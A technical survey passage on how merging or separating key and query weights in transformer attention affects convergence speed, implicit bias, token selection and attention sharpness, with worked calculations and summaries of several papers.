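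A model that learns without the steps may generalize less well. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a two-layer softmax transformer with two heads per layer to continue sequences that go around a circle of eight numbers in jumps of fixed size. Training included jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, but not −2. The model trained with SGD handled the jump of −2 nearly as well as the jump of 2, and it relied more on one head than on the other. The model trained with Muon used its heads more equally and did poorly on the jump of −2. They suggest that learning one head at a time helps a model find structure that related tasks share. The experiment covers one small task, and both models had separate key and query weights, so it does not test whether merging the weights would also hurt generalization.

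## Which version converges faster?

Neither version is faster throughout training. Separate weights learn slowly near zero, as seen in the plateaus of the last section, but they speed up once both are large because they are multiplied together. Which version is faster therefore depends on where training starts, how long it runs and the step size.

### A slow start and a fast finish

Take two tokens, hold the value weights fixed, and let $w$ be the better token's lead in attention score. As softmax saturates, the pull of the loss on $w$ shrinks roughly like $e^{-w}$. Suppose it equals $e^{-w}$ from the start. Merged weights and balanced separate weights then follow

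$$\frac{dw}{dt} = e^{-w} \ \text{ (merged)}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dt} = 2w\,e^{-w} \ \text{ (separate)},$$

and the time to get from $w_0$ to $w$ is

$$e^{w} - e^{w_0} \ \text{ (merged)}, \qquad \frac12\int_{w_0}^{w}\frac{e^u}{u}\,du \ \text{ (separate)}.$$

The table uses $w_0 = 0.0001$. In its last two rows, training starts with an imbalance $c = k^2 - q^2$, which changes the factor $2w$ to $\sqrt{c^2+4w^2}$.

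| Weights | Time to $w = 1$ (73% attention) | Time to $w = 5$ (99.3%) | Time to $w = 10$ (99.995%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 1.7 | 147 | 22,000 |
| Separate, balanced | 5.3 | 24 | 1,250 |
| Separate, $c = 0.1$ | 2.5 | 22 | 1,250 |
| Separate, $c = 1$ | 1.2 | 20 | 1,240 |

Balanced separate weights stay below $w = 0.1$ for 3.5 of their first 5.3 units of time. They overtake merged weights at $w \approx 2.1$, after about 6.9 units, and their advantage then grows roughly in proportion to $w$. Separate weights with an imbalance of 1 lead from the start, because $\sqrt{1+4w^2}$ is never below 1.

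A smaller starting value $w_0$ slows separate weights surprisingly little. Dividing $w_0$ by 100 adds only 2.3 units to their time. Merged weights would reach $w = 5$ first only if $w_0$ were below about $10^{-110}$.

The approximation $e^{-w}$ for the pull is accurate only for large $w$. With a linear loss and token values that differ by 1, the exact pull is $1/(e^w + 2 + e^{-w})$. Merged weights then reach $w = 1$ at time 4.4 and $w = 5$ at time 158, while balanced separate weights reach $w = 1$ at time 18.7 and $w = 5$ at time 40. The separate weights overtake the merged weights at $w \approx 2.9$, instead of at 2.1 as under the approximation.

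In a full matrix, each direction grows at its own rate, so some directions may be well past the crossover while others are still near zero.

### The step size can reverse the result

These times apply when both versions use the same learning rate. A merged run with a learning rate six times as large would reach $w = 5$ at the same time as the separate run. If the loss has its minimum at finite weights, the largest usable learning rate matters even more.

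Let the loss be $\tfrac12(w-5)^2$, again with $w_0 = 0.0001$. Under gradient flow, merged weights take 6.9 units of time to come within 0.1% of the minimum, and balanced separate weights take only 1.8. But the curvature at the minimum is 1 for merged weights and $k^2 + q^2 = 10$ for separate ones, so gradient descent becomes unstable there at step sizes above 2 for merged weights and 0.2 for separate ones. If each version uses half its limit, merged weights reach the minimum in one step, and separate weights take 16 steps to come within 0.1% of it. Merged weights are no longer slower near the minimum because they can use larger steps, while separate weights still start slowly.

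Normalized gradient descent gives every step the same length $\eta$, so a merged $w$ grows by $\eta$ per step. For a balanced pair, the length of the vector $(k,q)$ grows by $\eta$ per step, and $w$ is half the square of that length. In units of $1/\eta$ steps, $w$ reaches 1, 5 and 100 after 1, 5 and 100 units with merged weights, and after 1.4, 3.1 and 14 units with separate weights. Separate weights still overtake merged ones, but neither version needs exponentially many steps to reach a large score gap.

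### Merged weights with normalized steps

The earlier of two notable rates for merged softmax attention also relies on normalized steps. Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, freeze the output head and train $W$ from a small initialization in any direction. They assume that some $W$ satisfies the margin constraints and that all non-optimal tokens in a sequence have equal value.

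They also need the tokens to be nearly orthogonal. Every token's squared length must be at least $4nT\Upsilon$ times the size of its inner product with any non-optimal token from another sequence, where $\Upsilon$ depends on the token values. But optimal tokens from sequences with the same label must overlap strongly compared with tokens from sequences with different labels.

For 100 sequences of ten tokens and $\Upsilon = 1$, the factor is 4000. Random unit vectors typically have inner products around $1/\sqrt d$, so they would need a dimension of about 16 million to meet the condition. The condition also prevents a non-optimal token from appearing in any other sequence, because its inner product with an identical copy is its squared length. Ordinary text violates this because common words recur across sequences.

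Under these assumptions, there is a constant $C$ such that after enough steps

$$\left\langle \frac{W_t}{\|W_t\|_F},\ \frac{W^{\mathrm{mm}}}{\|W^{\mathrm{mm}}\|_F}\right\rangle \ \ge\ 1 - \frac{C}{t^{3/4}},$$

where $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ is the Frobenius max-margin solution. Vasudeva and colleagues also state a rate of $t^{-3/4}$ for the distance between the two unit matrices. The bound above implies only $t^{-3/8}$, because the squared distance is twice the shortfall of the inner product from 1. At that rate, cutting the distance by a factor of ten takes about 460 times as many steps.

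The proof shows that once $W$ is large, the downhill direction's component along $W^{\mathrm{mm}}$ is at least nearly as large as its component along $W$. Steps therefore gradually turn $W$ towards the max-margin direction. To handle many sequences, Vasudeva and colleagues sort them by how well the current direction satisfies their constraints. Sequences with a large margin contribute exponentially little to the gradient, so they can't outweigh the ones that still violate their constraints.

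Attention converges much faster than direction. The norm of $W$ grows in proportion to $t$, as in the scalar case, and the optimal token's share of attention eventually satisfies

$$s_{i,\mathrm{opt}_i} \ge \frac{1}{1 + (T-1)\,e^{-\eta t/(8B^2\Lambda^2)}},$$

where $B$ is the largest token length and $\Lambda = \|W^{\mathrm{mm}}\|_F$. So this theorem does identify which tokens training selects, and they are the optimal ones.

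Vasudeva and colleagues prove a similar result for the Polyak step size, which is the excess loss divided by twice the squared gradient norm. It was even faster in their synthetic tests, but it requires knowing the lowest attainable loss. When they also train the output head, the rate for the direction of $W$ drops to $1/\log t$, up to a fixed tolerance. Their proof in this case uses steps for $W$ that shrink like $1/t$, so the norm of $W$ grows only like $\log t$.

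They also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. SGD with normalized or Polyak steps trained much faster than plain SGD and about as fast as Adam. BERT has separate key and query weights, so the benefit of adaptive steps isn't limited to the merged model.

### Merged weights with preconditioning

Goel and colleagues prove an exponential convergence rate for merged weights in networks of any depth, but for a different problem. The tokens are Gaussian vectors with covariance $\Sigma$, and the network must predict $\Phi x$ plus noise from each token $x$, where $\Phi$ is a fixed matrix. All $n$ training inputs are in one context and attend to each other.

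With very many Gaussian tokens, softmax attention becomes linear in the query $z$. Softmax multiplies the density of the tokens by $\exp(x^\top Wz)$, which shifts their mean from zero to $\Sigma Wz$. A layer with value matrix $U$ and a skip connection therefore outputs $z + U\Sigma Wz$. A single layer has to learn $U\Sigma W = \Phi - I$, which again involves a product of two unknown matrices, $U$ and $W$.

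Their algorithm, Hera, takes gradient steps in coordinates where each layer's input tokens have identity covariance, then converts the result back to $U$ and $W$. In the original coordinates, this is a preconditioned gradient step. The preconditioner comes largely from the covariance of the tokens, whereas the one implicit in balanced separate training comes from $W$.

Hera itself has no convergence guarantee. The theorem covers a variant, Hera-PSD, that writes each layer's contribution as $BSB^\top$ with $S = (I + R^\top R)^{-1}$. It trains $B$ and $R$ and adds a penalty that keeps their sizes in proportion. After $t$ steps, the excess of the expected loss over the noise level is at most

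$$\|X_\star\|_F^2\,e^{-ct} + \text{a term of order } 1/n, \qquad X_\star = (\Phi - I)\Sigma^{1/2},$$

up to logarithms in the second term. The rate $c$ does not depend on the number of layers. The target $X_\star$ must be symmetric and positive definite.

The initialization avoids the slow start of a matrix product because no direction has to grow from nearly zero. It uses a known lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of $X_\star$ and, for a single layer, starts every direction at about a quarter of that bound.

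The rate is "fast" in form, but the speed it guarantees can be very low. For one layer with $d = 1$, $\Sigma = 1$ and $\Phi = 2$, the paper's formulas give $c \approx 9\times10^{-8}$, or about 25 million steps for each tenfold reduction of the first term. Its sample conditions require at least 500 million training pairs for $d = 2$ and 95% confidence. Real runs presumably do far better than these worst-case constants imply.

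The theorem's conditions also keep every attention score in the first layer below 0.01 in size, so no token gets more than about 2% more attention than another under the same query. A very large value matrix compensates for the small scores. Because attention stays almost uniform, the result doesn't apply to token selection, the case Vasudeva and colleagues study, in which attention concentrates on one token.

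Goel and colleagues tested their algorithms, without the penalty, on forecasting the next state of a chaotic system. After 4,096 updates of a three-layer model, the mean squared test error was 0.041 for Hera, 0.273 for Hera-PSD, 1.83 for Muon and 2.22 for AdamW. All four runs used merged weights, so the results show how much the speed of merged training depends on the optimizer, but not whether merged training is faster than separate training.

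### Separate weights with noise and a penalty

A general guarantee for separate weights comes from Sun, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Stochastic Training of Multi-Headed Attention and Understanding LoRA*. They train $K$ and $Q$ in any number of softmax heads, with a fixed value matrix and squared loss, and put no conditions on the data beyond finite size. They model SGD by a stochastic differential equation, which is gradient flow with random noise:

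$$d\theta = -\nabla V(\theta)\,dt + \sqrt{s}\,dB_t.$$

Here $\theta$ contains all the key and query weights, $B_t$ is Brownian motion, and $s$ corresponds to the learning rate. The loss $V$ includes a penalty proportional to $r^2\log(1+r^2)$ for each head, where $r^2 = \|K\|_F^2 + \|Q\|_F^2$.

In the long run, the weights spend time near $\theta$ in proportion to $e^{-2V(\theta)/s}$, so a smaller $s$ concentrates them where the loss is low. Sun and colleagues prove that the process approaches this distribution exponentially fast. For any $\varepsilon$, a small enough $s$ and a long enough run bring the expected penalized loss within $\varepsilon$ of its global minimum.

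The required training time is of order $\tfrac1\varepsilon e^{1/\varepsilon}$, up to logarithmic and other factors. Even with a constant of 1 in the exponent, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 0.05 makes the run 44,000 times as long. The constant in the bound is usually much larger. With four heads, 256 tokens, and norms of at most 1 for the inputs, outputs and value matrix, the bound contains a factor of $e^{4225/s}$.

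The penalty has to grow slightly faster than $r^2$, so the theorem doesn't quite cover ordinary weight decay. Sun and colleagues say a penalty is needed because some matrices $A$ change $K$ and $Q$ without changing their product. The loss stays constant along these directions out to infinity, so $e^{-2V/s}$ has an infinite integral and can't describe a probability distribution. But merged weights would need a penalty too, because the softmax output is bounded and the unpenalized loss therefore can't keep $W$ from diverging to infinity.

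The speed bound relies only on the loss being bounded and on the form of the penalty. It applies equally to a merged matrix with the same kind of penalty, so it can't show which version converges faster.

The theorem also does not identify the selected tokens or describe the minimum in any detail, though the factorization identity implies that the penalty still favours a small nuclear norm.

In an experiment with SGD on a fluid-flow problem, Sun and colleagues reduced the learning rate from 0.006 to 0.003 and then to 0.0005. The training error fell further after each reduction but took more epochs to level off, as the theory predicts.

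### Separate weights under sign descent

Li and colleagues follow separate $K$ and $Q$ throughout training on a small classification task. Each input has two tokens. One is a signal, $\mu$ or $-\mu$ depending on the label, and the other is strong random noise with few nonzero entries. They also train the value weights, and they use sign descent, which takes equal-sized steps, as a stand-in for Adam.

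The value weights quickly fit the noise in the training examples. The key and query responses to noise tokens then come to have the same sign. In one run, Li and colleagues tracked 2,000 pairs of these responses. About half had matching signs at the start, and 1,967 did by step 10. When the signs differ, both responses shrink until the one smaller in magnitude crosses zero, and then they grow together. This crossing could not happen under balanced gradient flow.

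The responses to the signal take their signs from the majority of the responses to the noise, and grow more slowly. Under a noise query, the signal token's attention then falls like $e^{-at^2}$ for some constant $a$. The exponent contains $t^2$ because the score multiplies the key and query responses, which both grow linearly. Under sign descent, the scores of a merged matrix would grow only linearly, so separate weights would again be slower at first and faster later.

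The theorem shows that, with high probability, the training loss falls below $\varepsilon$ within a number of steps proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. It also identifies which tokens training selects. Attention moves almost entirely to the noise token in every training example, and these tokens are useless for new examples. The logistic loss on new data stays at a constant level, although the error rate can still vary with the size of the initial weights.

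The logarithmic rate comes more from the value weights than from attention. The training loss is still of constant size after the signs of the key and query responses have settled. It then falls exponentially as the value weights' response to the noise keeps growing by a steady amount each step.

The theorem assumes very large $d$, strong noise and at least on the order of $m^4$ training examples, or about 17 million for $m = 64$. Li and colleagues found that ordinary gradient descent trained more slowly than sign descent but generalized better, and that Adam resembled sign descent. They did not train a merged model, so their results do not show whether separating the weights contributed to the poor generalization.

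### A direct comparison

Li, Bai and Huang (2025), in *Spin glass model of in-context learning*, trained both versions on the same task, in-context regression with linear attention. Each input has $D = 20$ independent normal entries, and each sequence has $N = 100$ examples. They fixed the value matrix to the identity and used full-width heads and no weight decay. The best solution has the identity matrix in the block of $W$ that compares inputs.

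Their merged model has 441 weights, 21 of which never affect the prediction. They compared the two versions in detail for two amounts of data:

| Training sequences | Training | Test error | Learned matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Similar dynamics | Lower with separate weights | Wrong structure in both |
| 720 | Separate slightly faster on test tasks | Very similar | Nearly diagonal in both |

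With 720 sequences, the separate weights converge slightly faster, which fits the earlier formulas. Near $W = I$, balanced separate weights move twice as fast as merged ones at the same learning rate. The long steps described in the last section are unlikely here because the value weights are fixed, the heads are wide and all input directions are equally strong.

The lower error with 120 sequences is harder to explain. A preference for low rank is probably not the reason, since the identity has full rank. Merged training has 420 relevant weights but only 120 equations, so at least 300 directions of $W$ keep their random starting values. The merged test error therefore depends on the size of those values, which the comparison does not vary. Separate training would mix the starting values differently, and this alone could change the error.

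Li, Bai and Huang justify merging on the grounds that both versions find the same optimal structure when data is plentiful. Merging also makes their theory possible, because the squared error is then quadratic in the weights and they can treat the weights as a spin glass, a physical system whose variables interact in pairs. With separate weights, the error would contain products of four weights. They state in the main text that training with separate weights gives the same performance, but this holds only for 720 sequences and not for the 120-sequence case in their appendix.

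Their evidence supports merging for faster convergence in linear attention when there are enough data to determine a unique solution. They also trained softmax models with separate weights, which had higher test errors on this linear task, but those models had trainable value weights, and they trained no softmax models with merged weights for comparison. The experiments therefore don't show which version is faster with softmax, where the gradient shrinks as the weights grow and the scalar model predicts the largest difference.

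## Do merged and separate training learn the same attention patterns?

In small random problems, heads trained with merged and separate weights usually select the same tokens on the training data. Even when the two heads select the same tokens on every training input, they can differ in how sharply they attend to those tokens when training stops and in how they attend to new inputs.

### Which tokens training selects

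Tarzanagh and colleagues found that as $d$ grows, the share of random problems in which training selects all the optimal tokens approaches 100% with both merged and separate weights. The other runs converged to the max-margin solution for other locally optimal tokens, or did not converge to any such solution. The same trend appeared when they varied the number of sequences, or of tokens per sequence, between 5 and 20.

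Success rates near 100% imply that the two versions agree on most problems. If each finds the optimal tokens in 98% of the same problems, they select the same tokens in at least 96% of them. But two versions that each succeed in 60% of problems might both succeed in only 20%. Tarzanagh and colleagues compared only the success rates, not the tokens selected in each problem. They also left out near ties, where the two versions might differ most. In every sequence, the optimal token's value was at least 0.1 above the others, because their runs did not reliably find the best token when the gap was smaller.

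Training either version can end at tokens other than the optimal ones, since tokens with almost no attention barely affect the gradient. Tarzanagh and colleagues found that when the optimal tokens had only a small margin, or when no $W$ could separate them, merged training tended to end at other tokens with a larger margin relative to the Frobenius norm. Training separate weights may instead lead to tokens with a large margin relative to the nuclear norm, which could be different tokens.

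A small change to the two-query example shows how. In the original example, the Frobenius solution has columns $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.5, 0.866)$, and the nuclear solution uses $(1, 0.577)$ for both columns. We add the token $b = (-0.2, 1)$ to the first sequence and set the head to $v = (1, 2)$. Then $b$ has value 1.8 and $a_1$ has value 1, so $a_1$ is the wrong token to select.

Merged weights favour the Frobenius solution for $a_1$ and $a_2$, under which the score of $a_1$ is 1 above that of the zero token and 1.2 above that of $b$. Selecting $a_1$ is the wrong choice, but it is locally optimal because $b$ does not have the next-highest score. Merged training that starts with large enough weights in this direction therefore keeps selecting $a_1$. Separate weights favour the nuclear solution, under which the score of $a_1$ is only 0.62 above that of $b$. At large weights, $b$ then gets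 far more attention than the zero token, and because $b$ has a higher value, training moves attention away from $a_1$.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* studies a task where the right token to attend to is known. The context consists of random vectors, one of which is correlated with the query, and the model has to output the vector that follows the correlated one. In a minimal model with merged weights, attention concentrated on the correct match in the runs that reached a very small loss. Full Llama 3-style transformers, which have separate key and query weights, also learned heads that attend almost entirely to the right positions. These transformers differ from the minimal model in much more than merging, and the paper leaves open how separating the weights would change the minimal model's bias.

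With a nonlinear output head, the best attention pattern may select several tokens. Tarzanagh and colleagues predict that the merged matrix $W$ then has a finite part, which sets how attention is divided among the selected tokens, and a growing part, which suppresses the rest. In dimensions of 8 or more, their prediction had an average correlation above 0.99 with the trained $W$, after they excluded runs without a clear split between selected and suppressed tokens. They did not repeat this test with separate weights.

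### New queries and new contexts

In the original two-query example, both solutions select the right token for the training queries $e_1$ and $e_2$. For the unseen query $e_1 - e_2$, the Frobenius solution gives

$$W(e_1 - e_2) = a_1 - a_2 = (0.5,\, -0.866),$$

while the nuclear solution gives zero, because its two columns are equal. Every token then has a score of 0, and attention is uniform.

The table lists the attention each solution puts on $a_1$, $a_2$ and the zero token when all three appear together. Both solutions are scaled by 10, so that in each training sequence the right token's score is 10 higher than the other token's and it gets 99.995% of the attention.

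| Query | Frobenius solution | Nuclear solution |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | 99.3%, 0.7%, 0.005% | 50%, 50%, 0.002% |
| $e_1 + e_2$ | 50%, 50%, almost 0 | 50%, 50%, almost 0 |
| $e_1 - e_2$ | 99.3%, 0.005%, 0.7% | 33.3% each |

The query $e_1$ and the tokens $a_1$ and $a_2$ all occurred in training, but $e_1$ never occurred with both tokens in the same context, so the two solutions disagree on that combination. They agree on $e_1 + e_2$, so a test on that query would not reveal the difference.

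The two training sequences fit two different rules, so neither solution is right in general. If both queries should attend to the same feature, the nuclear solution matches the rule, and the Frobenius solution gives $a_1$ more weight under $e_1$ only because of an accident of the training data. If each query should attend to its own token, the Frobenius solution is closer to the rule.

When the rule is known, we can measure which version comes closer to it. In the solvable model of Boncoraglio and colleagues, the test error is the average squared difference between the learned attention weights and the target's on new sequences. As described earlier, the factorized model had a lower test error on low-rank targets, so its attention was closer to the target's. That comparison used tied key and query weights.

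A further difference arises when the training queries don't span the whole space. Let $z_\perp$ be a vector orthogonal to all of them. Every term of the gradient $G$ ends in some $z_i^\top$, so $Gz_\perp = 0$. Under merged training, $Wz_\perp$ keeps its initial value forever. Under separate training, $Q^\top z_\perp$ keeps its initial value, but the attention score is

$$x^\top K\,(Q^\top z_\perp),$$

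and $K$ grows. A separate head can therefore attend more and more sharply under a query unlike any it has trained on, with the initial weights determining which tokens it prefers.

Suppose we add a third dimension to the two-query example and train a head with $m = 1$ until it approximates the nuclear solution with a score gap of 10. $K$ then has a length of about 4. If the third entry of $Q$ started at 0.1, a unit token along $K$ gets a score of 0.4 under the query $e_3$, so it receives 1.5 times as much attention as a zero token. If that entry started at 1, the ratio is 57. This effect doesn't appear in the theorems about the direction of $W$ because they divide by the norm of $W$, which grows faster than these scores. Weight decay removes the effect because it makes $Q^\top z_\perp$ shrink exponentially.

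The effect of merging also depends on the head dimension $m$. *Phase Transitions in Attention* takes a Bayesian approach, in which $K$ and $Q$ have independent Gaussian priors. If $m$ is much larger than $d$, each entry of their product is a sum of many independent terms, so the product is close to Gaussian and the prior acts like a Frobenius penalty. For $m$ near $d$, typical singular values lie where the penalty changes from Frobenius to nuclear. The paper concludes that merging is benign for very wide heads. This does not cover real heads, where $m$ is smaller than $d$.

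### Sharpness when training stops

Vashisht and Ramaswamy compared sharpness directly. Their model trains both the key-query weights, which determine where the head attends, and the output-value weights, which turn the result into a prediction. Each pair can be merged or separate, which makes four combinations.

Their synthetic task has four classes of sequences. Each class has ten relevant tokens of its own, and all classes share ten tokens that carry no information about the class. The model must predict the next token, which depends on the class. They trained each combination with SGD until the loss was at most 0.001, and averaged the results over five random seeds. For each test sequence, they recorded the share of attention on relevant tokens and the probability of the correct answer.

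All four combinations predicted the answer with high confidence, but their attention differed. Isolating the effect of merging $K$ and $Q$ requires comparing models with the same kind of output-value weights. When those weights were merged, the models with merged and separate $K$ and $Q$ both attended mostly to the relevant tokens. Attention was apparently sharper with separate $K$ and $Q$, since a higher key-query learning rate made the fully merged model resemble that version. When the output-value weights were also separate, the model often answered correctly while paying little attention to the relevant tokens. Vashisht and Ramaswamy do not discuss how merging only $K$ and $Q$ changes that result.

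They attribute much of the difference to the output-value weights. To test this, they fixed the share of attention on relevant tokens, trained only the output-value weights, and measured how much the loss would fall if that share rose by 0.005. With separate output-value weights, the loss was already near zero at a share of 0.2, and at shares of 0.4 or more, extra attention would soon barely reduce it. With merged output-value weights, the loss fell more slowly, so extra attention would still reduce it later in training. A head thus stops sharpening once the rest of the model has learned to keep the loss low without sharper attention.

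### The growth laws

Vashisht and Ramaswamy also derive how fast the two parts grow when both are merged and start at zero. They assume $M$ equally frequent classes with $b$ relevant tokens each, all orthogonal, and common tokens that are orthogonal to them and average to zero. Each matrix then keeps a fixed direction, and only its size changes. The size $\mu_{QK}$ is the lead of relevant tokens over common ones in attention score. If $\alpha$ is the total attention on relevant tokens, $\alpha\mu_{OV}$ is the lead of the correct class in the model's output. With learning rates $\eta_{QK}$ and $\eta_{OV}$,

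$$\dot\mu_{OV} = \frac{\eta_{OV}}{b}\,\alpha\,p, \qquad \dot\mu_{QK} = \frac{\eta_{QK}(M-1)}{Mb^2}\,\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{OV}\,p, \qquad p = \frac{1}{e^{\alpha\mu_{OV}} + M - 1},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each wrong class.

Since $p$ falls exponentially as $\mu_{OV}$ grows, $\mu_{OV}$ grows only like $\log t$. The equation for $\mu_{QK}$ has an extra factor $\mu_{OV}$, because attending to the right tokens helps only as far as the output-value weights can use them. Dividing one equation by the other gives

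$$\frac{d\mu_{QK}}{d\mu_{OV}} = \frac{\eta_{QK}}{\eta_{OV}}\cdot\frac{M-1}{Mb}\,(1-\alpha)\,\mu_{OV}.$$

While $\alpha$ stays away from 1, $\mu_{QK}$ therefore grows like $\mu_{OV}^2$, that is, like $\log^2 t$ times the ratio of the learning rates. This growth eventually slows because $1-\alpha$ shrinks like $e^{-\mu_{QK}}$ near saturation. By the same equation, $\mu_{QK}$ then grows only like about $2\log\log t$.

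The last equation doesn't involve time, so it also gives the sharpness at a chosen loss. With the values from one of their simulations (five classes, $b = 50$, and sequences with five relevant and 50 common tokens), uniform attention puts 9% on the relevant tokens. At a loss of 0.01, the equation gives them a share of 11% if the key-query learning rate is a hundredth of the other, 36% if the two are equal, and 96% if it is a hundred times as large. With equal rates, training further to a loss of 0.001 raises the share to 44%, so sharpness depends on when training stops as well as on the learning rates.

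These laws describe merged weights, but the preconditioner extends them to separate ones. On these data, all nonzero singular values of the key-query product equal $b\mu_{QK}$, and those of the output-value product equal $\sqrt b\,\mu_{OV}$. Balanced separate training that starts along the same directions therefore multiplies the speed of $\mu_{QK}$ by $2b\mu_{QK}$ and that of $\mu_{OV}$ by $2\sqrt b\,\mu_{OV}$. With equal learning rates and both sizes starting at 0.0001, solving the equations gives these shares at a loss of 0.01:

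| Key-query weights | Output-value weights | Attention on relevant tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | Merged | 36% |
| Separate | Merged | 99% |
| Merged | Separate | 10% |
| Separate | Separate | 10% |

The order fits what Vashisht and Ramaswamy describe. Separating $K$ and $Q$ sharpens attention greatly when the output-value weights are merged. When the output-value weights are separate, they grow faster as they get larger and reduce the loss before attention has changed much, so merging $K$ and $Q$ makes little difference. Starting both sizes at 0.01 instead raises the last row to 15% and leaves the third at 10%. The percentages depend on the idealized data and the aligned start, but they show that merging $K$ and $Q$ has no fixed effect on sharpness. A proof that merges $K$ and $Q$ and freezes the output head can't show how training the output-value weights changes that effect.

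### Real data

Vashisht and Ramaswamy then tested different learning rates on three datasets that label the relevant words. SQuAD contains questions about text passages, the subject-verb dataset tests grammatical agreement, and HateXplain contains posts labelled for hate speech. They used a six-layer model for SQuAD and one-layer models for the other two. The baseline used one learning rate throughout, while the comparison run multiplied the key-query rate by 20 for SQuAD, 100 for subject-verb agreement and 30 for HateXplain.

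| Dataset | Test performance | Examples with most attention on relevant tokens |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 56.11 → 56.86 | 12.65% → 42.95% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 92.43 → 93.41 | 41.67% → 76.85% |
| HateXplain | 55.74 → 56.90 | 0% → 43.50% |

Performance is measured by F1 score, the overlap with the correct answer, for SQuAD and by accuracy for the others. The figures are averages over five runs, and the increases in attention are far larger than their 95% intervals. Performance changed little, but the gain on subject-verb agreement also exceeds its intervals, so the two models were not quite equally good on that task. The effect was smaller in deeper models. On HateXplain, the share rose from 4.54% to 9.86% with two layers and from 8.89% to 12.89% with four.

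These runs are only indirect evidence about merging, because $K$ and $Q$ were separate in both the baseline and the comparison. They show that faster key-query learning can sharpen attention in real models. They relate to merging through the earlier approximation, which treats separate weights as merged weights with a rising learning rate and assumes balanced gradient flow. But Vashisht and Ramaswamy say they trained these models with AdamW, though their appendix lists SGD for subject-verb agreement. They also note that an adaptive optimizer alone doesn't produce the effect, so they had to raise the key-query learning rate by hand. A direct test would train the same models with merged and with separate key-query weights, keep the output-value weights the same, and compare attention at equal loss.

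### Is sharper attention a better explanation?

A diffuse attention map can understate how much a model relies on the relevant tokens. In the idealized model behind the growth laws, common tokens have no effect on the output-value part, so the prediction depends entirely on the relevant tokens, whether they get 10% of the attention or 99%. Larger output-value weights make up for the weaker attention. People often read attention weights as a list of the words a model relied on, and by that reading the baseline models look worse than the ones with faster key-query learning. Sharpening the attention makes the map easier to read but doesn't change which words matter.

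Vashisht and Ramaswamy also removed the most-attended words and measured how far the probability of the predicted answer fell. With faster key-query learning, this drop grew from 0.38 to 0.53 on SQuAD, from 0.24 to 0.30 on subject-verb agreement and from 0.40 to 0.48 on HateXplain. Keeping only the most-attended words also preserved the prediction better on all three datasets. The SQuAD results are clear, but the 95% intervals overlap on the other two datasets. For subject-verb agreement, the baseline's drop of 0.24 has an interval of ±0.14.

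Attention can also be sharply focused on the wrong tokens. In a toy task from *QUEST* (Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues, 2026), standard attention can give spurious tokens the largest key vectors and then fail on test data. The sign-descent model of Li and colleagues likewise put nearly all its attention on noise tokens while fitting its training set. Vashisht and Ramaswamy warn that sharper attention may not reliably explain a model's reasoning, even when it matches the annotations better, and they advise against relying on it alone in high-stakes settings.
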